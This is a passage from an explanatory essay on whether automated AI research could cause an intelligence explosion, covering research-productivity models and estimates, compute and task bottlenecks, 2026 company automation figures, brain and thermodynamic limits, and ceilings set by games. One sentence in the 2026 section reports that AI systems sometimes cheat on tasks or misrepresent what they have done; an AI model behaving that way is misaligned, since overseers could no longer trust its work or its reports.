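If R stays constant, growth slows whenever β is above zero, as Thorstad expects. But suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, so we can replace it with kA, where k is another constant:

(dA/dt)/A = δ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

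The growth rate now rises with A if r = λ/β is greater than 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is less than 1. The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year.

| β | r | Output per researcher after each doubling of A | Length of the first four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | falls by 29% | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | falls by 50% | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
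| 1.5 | 0.67 | falls by 65% | 12, 17, 24, 34 |

Research productivity falls in every row, but growth accelerates in the first row. Falling productivity is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, a steady pace or a slowdown.

Chips and crops show how much r depends on how fast a technology improves. When a technology and the research effort behind it both grow steadily, r is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. Chips improved by 35 per cent a year while effort grew by 6.8 per cent, so their r is about 5. Crop yields have grown by around 2 per cent a year at most while effort grew by about 5 per cent, so their r is 0.4 or less. Research productivity fell slightly faster in chips than in crops, but r is far above 1 for chips and well below 1 for crops because chips improved so much faster. Even an 18-fold increase in research effort was small compared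 with the improvement in chips.

Chips would not necessarily improve explosively if computers designed them, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as labour, and better software can't multiply equipment as it can labour. As Chan and colleagues explain, the r that matters for a software loop covers research labour alone and is lower. They also warn that assuming R rises in proportion to A is questionable when AI systems become more capable instead of cheaper, since a thousand average researchers may never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would have.

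Replacing human researchers with AI could also produce a large one-off gain, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems use about half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person up to eight hours. If an expert-level system needed no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. If r is below 1, such a workforce could still bring a burst of rapid progress that would later fade.

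### Estimates of r for AI software

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), compares progress in several kinds of software with the growth in research effort and puts r between 1 and 4. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these with his own estimate, Davidson and Houlden's estimate from the Forethought report on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, and an estimate for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues (2024).

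| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

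Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models lies entirely above it. Their interval for the third area, from 0.38 to 2.71, is the widest of their three. Ho and Whitfill report 90 per cent intervals and Tadepalli reports a 95 per cent interval, so the widths aren't strictly comparable. Together, the estimates make acceleration somewhat more likely than not if nothing else limits progress, but they don't rule out a slowdown.

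Ho and Whitfill's central values, averaged over the three areas, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so what takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. How long this acceleration could last depends on r and on how much room for improvement remains.

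The speed is less certain than this example suggests, because the example uses a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is possible if researchers learn a lot from each other, but most economists expect duplicated work to push λ below 1, and Tadepalli's model doesn't allow values above 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72, and progress takes nearly two years to become ten times as fast. With a lower λ, it would take longer. An estimate of r alone therefore shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how quickly.

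There are good reasons to think past data overstate r. Computing power grew rapidly while researchers were improving AI software, and some of the gains credited to their ideas, including much of the transformer's advantage, may have depended on that growth. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of progress. But most estimates of r consider only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Counting gains from later training and better tools could raise them.

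Research effort is also difficult to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and includes some who contributed little. Because r depends on growth rates, these errors matter only if they change over time, but the direction of any bias is unknown. Economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so the equations may not hold for an AI workforce that doubles every few months.

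### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as one quantity. In the usual model, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks and considers two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

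An intelligence explosion needs fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them. If AI becomes extremely efficient at 90 per cent of research tasks but can't do the other 10 per cent, progress eventually depends on the people doing those. If AI can do nearly everything but never becomes more efficient, companies have to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

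He calculates a separate r for each kind of progress. For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls, and gets about 1.33 doublings of efficiency a year. Staff at leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, so r for efficiency is 1.33 divided by 1.24, or 1.07.

This result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency is right. The estimate closest to what the model requires is based on the falling price of running AI models on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better chips. Used alone, it would give an r of 1.36. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, and would give an r of 0.10.

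Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He estimates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still requires people. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. On these assumptions, software progress reduces the share of work that requires people by about 69 per cent a year. A reduction of 28 per cent a year would make r equal to 1. His estimate of the capability r is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

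This estimate seems less secure than the one for efficiency, even though it is further above 1. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not match those of the tasks researchers do. If real research contains more very long tasks than METR's set, each doubling of the horizon would automate less of it.

When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, r was above 1 for both capability and efficiency in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. It was above 1 only for capability in 37 per cent, only for efficiency in 7 per cent, and for neither in the remaining 7 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that r was lower for efficiency than for capability in 80 per cent of simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress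 produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of anything else in the model.

### Experiments that have to wait for the world

Research could also slow down because it needs something that better software can't supply. In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools, but that its progress stays roughly steady while the resources going into it grow exponentially. When one part of such a system speeds up, other parts hold it back. Scientists often have to wait for an experiment to run, and faster analysis doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

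This argument is strong for medicine but weaker for AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. AI systems can change code, run it and see at once whether it works. The slowest step is training a new model, which can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new training run of that length, there could be at most four improvements a year, no matter how much better each model was than the last. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving one model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to train new ones faster. They found no direct evidence on how much either would help.

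Training also requires data, and the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. This is also possible to some extent in AI research but much less so in biology, so an AI system might become far better at designing its successors without improving as quickly at other sciences.

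### Computing power for experiments

A larger AI workforce would generate more ideas, but it would need computing power to test them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a purely software-driven explosion can't happen if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this bottleneck by themselves. If software became twice as efficient, an experiment of the old size would need half as much computing power, but researchers would need experiments twice as large to learn about the best models.

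The answer depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without more computing power. Between zero and 1, they help up to a limit, and above 1, enough of them can make up for any shortage. If researchers and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, an unlimited number of researchers could raise output at most 2-fold at a σ of 0.5 and 16-fold at 0.8. Tadepalli reports that existing estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, so the bottleneck could prevent an explosion or hardly matter. His own simulations leave out computing power for experiments.

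The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which shows that small experiments can miss what works best in a large model. But scaling laws let developers predict some features of large models from much smaller ones, and a bigger research workforce might find better ways to do this. Yudkowsky argues more generally that uranium doesn't try to push out a control rod, but an intelligent agent looks for ways around whatever is holding it back. This is a good reason not to assume that today's ratio of computing power to researchers is fixed, though it doesn't show that a workaround always exists.

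### Tasks that resist automation

Thorstad argues that one slow component can limit the speed of an entire process. If 90 per cent of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Similarly, if AI did 90 per cent of research instantly, people would still have to do the remaining 10 per cent.

Tadepalli's model shows that the limit can be much higher when researchers can do more of one task to make up for less of another. If a is the share of tasks that AI can do, then even with unlimited computing power, research output can rise at most by a factor of

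(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another. If σ is zero, automating 90 per cent of the tasks allows at most the tenfold increase in Thorstad's example. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold. With 99 per cent automated, the two limits rise to 100-fold and more than 100,000-fold. A forecast can therefore depend almost entirely on σ, and Tadepalli took his value from a general model of AI and the economy, not from measurements of AI research.

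The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Sustained acceleration therefore doesn't require full automation, as long as the share of work left to people keeps shrinking quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and others that reaches a similar conclusion for a model with both software and hardware. Nobody yet has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

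### Is human science a fair comparison?

Yudkowsky objects to using the history of science for a different reason. He thinks human science scales badly because of human institutions, so the small gains from adding scientists are weak evidence about how AI researchers would perform. People compete for credit, repeat experiments that others never published, and spend much of their careers learning what is already known. Bloom and colleagues mention research showing that inventors now file their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams, which suggests that the burden of learning is growing. Copies of an AI system could all start with the same knowledge and share new results immediately.

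Hanson doubts that such advantages would let one AI project get far ahead of others. Better ways to organise research are innovations too, and he expects most innovation to come as many small gains from many places. An AI project would have to find these gains while competing with people and machines around the world that are also looking for them.

The two positions partly address different questions. If AI researchers avoid duplicating work, λ rises and so does r. Bloom and colleagues consider 0.75 as an alternative value of λ for human research. Raising λ from 0.75 to 1 would increase r by a third, taking Tadepalli's efficiency estimate from 1.07 to about 1.43. r would rise whether the improvement came from one project or from the whole industry, so Hanson's argument bears more on who benefits than on whether progress accelerates.

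λ could also be lower for AI than for humans. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, so a million of them might duplicate more work than a million people would. Even perfect coordination would leave β unchanged, because the easy discoveries would still have been made already. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to doubt that human research gives the right value of λ for AI, but it doesn't show that the value would be higher.

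### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI says practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reports similarly wide use in its work on code, technical design and research ideas. Chan and colleagues collect these figures, which show a rapid change in how people work but not how much faster the research goes. If writing code took up 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would work only about 1.7 times as fast, unless instant coding also made new kinds of work possible.

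Anthropic has also published a broader measure, for which it divided its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual scores, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

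If the 26 per cent is accurate, Tadepalli's formula implies that even if AI did that work instantly, research output could rise at most 1.35-fold with no substitution between tasks, or about 2.2-fold with his value of σ. The actual gain is probably smaller, because supervising AI and correcting its mistakes also take time.

The share of work left to people fell from 99 to 74 per cent in about five months, roughly twice as fast as Tadepalli's capability condition requires. But some of that progress came from extra computing power. If better software accounted for 46 per cent of the progress, as he assumes for the time horizon, the capability r would be close to 1 instead of 2. Five months of self-reported data aren't enough to tell whether r is above or below 1.

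Current systems still have weaknesses that these percentages don't capture. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. Chan and colleagues conclude, citing a 2026 analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. Several people who signed the Chan assessment work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have better information than outsiders but also a stake in the answer.

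A better estimate of r would require data on how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. The companies have this data but have not published it in enough detail. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it.

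## How close the human brain is to biological and physical limits

If human brains are already close to the best that physics allows, AI research can't take machines far past the human level, however much it speeds up. Brains might be that close, because natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve nervous systems. Scientists can't directly measure how close brains are to this limit, but they can estimate what limits brain size and how much energy a computation needs.

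### Why evolution didn't make people smarter

If a simple change to the brain made people smarter with no drawbacks, natural selection should have spread it long ago. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) apply this reasoning to any proposed human enhancement, such as a drug that improves memory. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why people haven't already evolved that way. Without a good explanation, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation: circumstances may have changed, people may want something different from what selection favors, or evolution may have had no way to produce the change.

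Food supply is the clearest example of how circumstances have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain is 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and 60 per cent in newborns. For most of human history, a brain that needed more energy could have caused a person to starve, but few people in rich countries would mind having to eat more. The demands on the brain have changed too. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and an easily distracted person may have been quicker to notice a predator. Modern work rewards people who can concentrate on abstract problems for hours.

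The difference in goals matters because selection favours whatever leaves the most surviving descendants, while people also value abilities for their own sake. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this with a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a device for collecting rainwater. They are more cautious about claiming that evolution couldn't produce something, because it has often done things with primitive means that engineers can't do with advanced ones. But some designs, such as those using copper wires or pure silicon, are plainly out of its reach because animals have to grow from cells at body temperature. Selection may also be too weak to remove all the slightly harmful genetic variants that Hsu counted.

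These explanations all apply more strongly to machines than to people. A data centre has far more energy than a hunter-gatherer, its owners want it to produce research rather than offspring, and its chips contain materials that no animal can grow. The optimality argument is therefore good evidence that the brain is well designed for an organ made of cells and fuelled by wild food, but poor evidence about what an engineer could build from other materials.

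### What stops brains from growing

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.24 in a meta-analysis of more than 8,000 people, and 0.39 among healthy adults in the studies with better tests. The correlation was 0.276 in a sample of 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. At that value, brain volume accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in scores. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so a brain 10 per cent larger is associated with about four more IQ points.

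This doesn't prove that extra volume causes higher scores, since good childhood nutrition could increase both. Men also have larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in mean intelligence, so brain organisation can evidently make up for size. *Biology, geometry and information* makes a similar point about birds, which can be about as intelligent as mammals despite their small, light brains.

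Larger brains also have a wiring problem. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and the long-distance axons make up the brain's white matter. If every one of U processing units had its own line to every other, the brain would need

U × (U − 1)

lines. Ten units would need 90, but a thousand would need 999,000. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to get from any module to any other in about two steps. Even this partial wiring takes up a growing share of the brain as it gets larger. White matter makes up 9 per cent of the brain in pygmy marmosets, which are tiny monkeys, and about 35 per cent in humans. Hofman predicts that it would make up half the brain of a primate with a volume of 3,000 cm³.

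In a larger brain, the wires are longer, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but fewer of them fit into the same space. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* finds that keeping long-distance wiring apart from local circuits, as vertebrate brains do, helps reduce these delays. Folding the cortex also shortens the wires, up to a point. Nerve fibres must enter each fold through its base, and one model that Hofman describes predicts that the total area of these openings would start to shrink in brains larger than 2,800 cm³.

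In Hofman's model, the brain's processing power peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cm³. The parts of the brain beneath the cortex keep growing until that point, but in a larger brain the cortex and its wiring would crowd them out, and he expects the brain to become worse at combining information. He concludes that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". His numbers don't support such a strong claim, because 3,500 cm³ is about 2.6 times the size of today's average brain, and the whole increase since *Australopithecus* was only threefold.

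If the relationship between volume and IQ stayed the same up to Hofman's limit, the extra volume would add about 66 IQ points. That is a very long extrapolation, and his model implies that the gains would shrink well before the peak. His peak also assumes that the brain keeps the usual primate layout. Elephants have brains larger than 3,500 cm³, and the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice as many as a person. As far as anyone knows, neither animal is as intelligent as people, so these brains show that larger designs can work, but not that they would increase intelligence.

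Hofman argues that heat and energy supply alone probably wouldn't limit the human brain's size until it was at least ten times as large as it is now. He estimates that the brain gives off about 15 watts of heat, which the blood carries away, and he argues that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to serve a larger brain. But even if a body could keep a larger brain alive, the benefits may not justify the extra food it would need. Evolution has sometimes favored high energy use when it brought another advantage. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* gives the example of the squid's giant axon, which uses vastly more energy per signal than neurons in the mammalian cortex do but carries the signal much faster.

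Childbirth is a popular explanation for why human brains stopped growing, but the evidence is mixed. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* reports that, in UK Biobank data, women with wider birth canals walked more slowly and had more hip arthritis, while those with narrower ones had more emergency caesareans. But babies avoid some of the problem by growing most of their brain after birth. According to *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, a newborn has at most 30 per cent of its adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65 per cent in the great apes. *Take it to the limit* notes that researchers still disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply explains why human babies are born so undeveloped.

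*Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (2026) measured newborn heads and birth canals across the primates and found that some smaller species have an even tighter fit than humans, which weakens the case further. Hofman doubts that birth sets the limit, since a species can lengthen the period of growth after birth. A longer childhood also has a disadvantage, though, because it delays reproduction.

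### Which of these limits apply to machines

| Limit | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | about 20 watts, from food | as much as its owner can buy |
| Heat | blood carries it away | air, water or much colder liquids carry it away |
| Signal speed | up to about 100 metres a second | up to the speed of light |
| Size at birth | the head must fit through the pelvis | no limit |

Energy, heat and signal speed also limit machines, but much less tightly. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* calculates that machines can send signals about four million times as fast as axons do. A fast axon carries a signal 10 centimetres in a thousandth of a second, while light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in the same time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore have delays no longer than a brain's. If it also ran 10,000 times as fast as a brain, its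 delays would need to be 10,000 times shorter, so its parts would have to be within about 20 metres of each other. Machines thus face a trade-off between size and speed, as brains do, but they can be much larger and faster.

### Landauer's bound on energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it puts it in one fixed state whichever it was in before, and the lost information has to leave the computer as heat. The least possible heat is

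E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain using 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain. His main estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain's power supply would be enough to erase about 7 million bits per operation, if each erasure used the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

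The brain would be 7 million times less efficient than physics allows only if each operation had to erase exactly one bit. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the answer erases about 32 bits, and ordinary computer circuits also erase many intermediate results. If each operation took a thousand erasures, the gap would be 7,000-fold. But a computer could in principle avoid nearly all erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, which physicists call reversible computing. The minimum energy for an operation would then be close to zero, and the gap would have no upper limit. Carlsmith was also estimating what a machine would need to do the brain's work, which may be much less than everything the brain's cells do.

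Physicists disagree about how close the brain's efficiency is to Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the limit, and mentions biological systems that move billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. David Wolpert is more open to the idea. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), he says the brain's huge energy use is a reason to presume that evolution made it highly efficient. But he adds that scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes, so they can't state the problem precisely.

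### Cannell's case that the brain is efficient

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the practical limit for a device of its size. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could improve far beyond the human level. If Cannell is right, a machine that matched the brain would already have most of the possible gains in energy efficiency, so a sudden intelligence explosion would be less likely.

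Cannell first argues that a useful bit needs more energy than Landauer's minimum. At about 0.02 electronvolts (eV, the energy an electron gains from one volt), which is close to the minimum at room temperature, random heat produces the wrong result almost half the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is around 1 per cent, and at 1 eV errors are extremely rare. Reliable computing therefore takes about 50 times the minimum energy.

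He then applies this to the brain's wiring, treating a wire as a row of segments, each about a nanometre long, and assuming that a signal loses up to 1 eV in each. This model predicts fairly well how much energy wires in real computer chips use. For all the brain's wiring, at an average of ten bits a second, it gives a minimum of about 1 watt.

Synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, also need energy. Cannell compares each signal to an 8-bit multiplication done by adding up many small electric charges instead of by digital logic. Random noise affects the sum, so 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charges. For the whole brain, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. The brain actually uses about 10 watts by his figures and 20 by the usual ones, so there seems to be little waste left.

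The estimate for synapses depends heavily on their precision. Each extra bit requires about four times as many charges, so a 5-bit multiplication would need 1/64 as many as an 8-bit one. Cannell cites measurements of around 5 bits for the average precision of some synapses. If all synapses had that precision, their minimum power would fall to a few thousandths of a watt. He answers that a minority of very precise synapses would use most of the energy. That is possible, but the estimate then depends on how many of them there are.

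### The replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes each of these steps. A reliable bit needs a lot of energy while it is stored, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Digital logic could multiply two 8-bit numbers using as little as 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's method. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with little loss, although superconductors need intense cooling.

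Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they process, as brains do. He considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections on a chip, and notes that very few people work on reversible computing. In the discussion of the post, he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". That change makes his claim much easier to defend, but the claim no longer follows from the laws of thermodynamics. It now depends on a forecast that engineers won't find a practical way to recover the energy, which makes the ceiling much less secure than one based on physics.

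The two sides also disagreed about heat. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power output would reach about 1,180 kelvins, hot enough to melt aluminium, if it could lose heat only by radiation. A critic objected that blood, water or liquid nitrogen could cool a smaller device far better, and Cannell answered that any coolant can remove only a limited amount of heat through a given surface. Both points are sound, so shrinking the device would be harder than the critic suggests but easier than Cannell's radiation calculation suggests. Cooling the device to 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, would cut Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit to about a quarter of its room-temperature value, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

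Even if Cannell is right about energy, electricity is cheap compared with skilled work. A machine that needed a thousand times as much power as a brain would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. One comment on *Brain Efficiency* calls an estimate of $2,000 a year for each AI worker nothing for a system that could do a person's job. The machines' power use would limit how many of them the world could run, but it wouldn't prevent any of them from being smarter than a person.

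### Speed, copying and algorithms

Some ways of surpassing the brain don't require better energy efficiency. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second at most. It argues that even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural signal, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

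Cannell agrees that computers are faster but points out that speed takes power. By his figures, a machine as efficient as the brain would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times. The energy needed for each thought stays the same. The harder problem is moving data from memory quickly enough. Cannell estimates that one graphics chip from 2021 could do a brain's calculations at the brain's speed but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. It would take about a thousand chips to hold one artificial brain, and they could then run a thousand copies of it at once, so it's easier to run many minds on such hardware than one very fast mind.

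Once digitized, the information in a brain's connections would take little time or energy to copy. At 5 bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would fill about 60 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transmit in an hour and a half. A person needs more than 20 years of upbringing and education to become a researcher, and that training can't be copied into anyone else. Thermodynamics places no meaningful limit on digital copying, because Landauer's minimum energy for writing that many bits is about a millionth of a joule.

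Landauer's bound doesn't limit the quality of an algorithm either. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of a million has to check 500,000 entries on average. If the list is in alphabetical order, they can start in the middle and rule out half of what remains with each check, so 20 checks are enough. Even if each check uses as much energy as before, the search takes 25,000 times fewer checks.

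Cannell thinks the brain's algorithms are also good, partly because the same evolutionary process produced both them and the hardware. He says the brain is so slow that it has to solve problems in very few steps. Recognising a face takes a fraction of a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred neurons to fire one after another. He admits that his argument about software is "softer and less quantitative". The argument is plausible for vision and movement, which brains have had hundreds of millions of years to improve, but not for everything people do. If someone takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, their brain uses about 1,200 joules. A computer chip can do it with less than a billionth of a joule, more than a trillion times as efficiently. Scientific reasoning is nearly as recent as arithmetic, so the brain's algorithms for it may also leave a lot of room for improvement,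 though such reasoning may depend on older abilities that work very well.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Engineers have had a long time to compete with evolution at flying. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals and nine machines on how far they fly per unit of energy, and on that figure multiplied by their mass, which gives credit for carrying more weight. In October 2022, AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone. These are the average scores for some of the flyers.

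| Flyer | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) | Mass × distance per energy (kilogram-metres per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model plane that crossed the Atlantic | 32 | 0.12 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 1,490 | 111.7 |

In the original comparison, the albatross beat the best machine by a factor of two to eight once mass was included. After the update, AI Impacts concluded that engineers win on that measure, because the Zephyr scores about 50 times as high as the albatross. But the Zephyr's score leaves out most of the aircraft's energy, which comes from the sun. The two figures in its row imply a 75-kilogram aircraft that flies a metre on 0.67 joules, which would require drag of less than a thousandth of its weight. The drag on the best gliders is about a seventieth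 of their weight. The albatross also gets uncounted energy from the wind, so the scores don't clearly show whether birds or engineers are more efficient.

A monarch butterfly can fly about 200 times as far as the Zephyr on the same amount of energy, partly because it weighs only about half a gram. *Flights of wonder*, a post about the original study, estimates that a monarch can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. Animals also repair themselves, find their own fuel and reproduce, which no aircraft can do.

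Aircraft can fly much faster than flying animals and carry much more. A 747 uses more than 100 million times as much energy per kilometre as a monarch butterfly, but airlines bought it because it could take hundreds of passengers across an ocean in a few hours. AI developers could similarly accept a machine much less efficient than a brain if it did research that people couldn't do.

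## Limits set by the tasks themselves

No machine can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because either player can always force a draw. The game itself sets this limit. If the tasks that matter most have similar limits, a machine could think much better than people and still get only slightly better results.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a task can leave little room for improvement either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example of a task that is too hard, and places chess in between because people make many mistakes that a better player can avoid.

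### Perfect play

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that a game of draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. No future program can beat one that already plays perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for a similar proof, but most experts expect the same result.

Chess programs far surpassed people before they came near that ceiling. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading chess engine in 2016. A gap of 476 points means Komodo should score about 94 per cent against Carlsen at his peak, counting a draw as half a win. By 2025 the best engines had ratings of around 3,650 on one widely used list, which would raise the expected score to almost 99 per cent. These comparisons are rough, because engines' ratings come mostly from games against each other.

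Stronger chess players draw more often. All twelve regular games of the 2018 world championship match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were draws. Nearly all top-level games in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, are also draws. Organisers of engine tournaments now choose unbalanced opening positions so that fewer games are drawn.

Frequent draws also hold ratings down. If an engine draws nine out of ten games against a perfect player and loses the other, the perfect player scores 55 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points. Near the ceiling, a rating gap is therefore a poor measure of how much better one player understands the game.

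Handicap games can reveal differences in skill that don't show up in games played on equal terms. In 2007 the engine Rybka started each of eight games a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and won the match by 5.5 to 2.5. In 2016 the engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, a different handicap in each of four games. It drew three and won the last, in which Nakamura had four free moves at the start. More recently, versions of the engine Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

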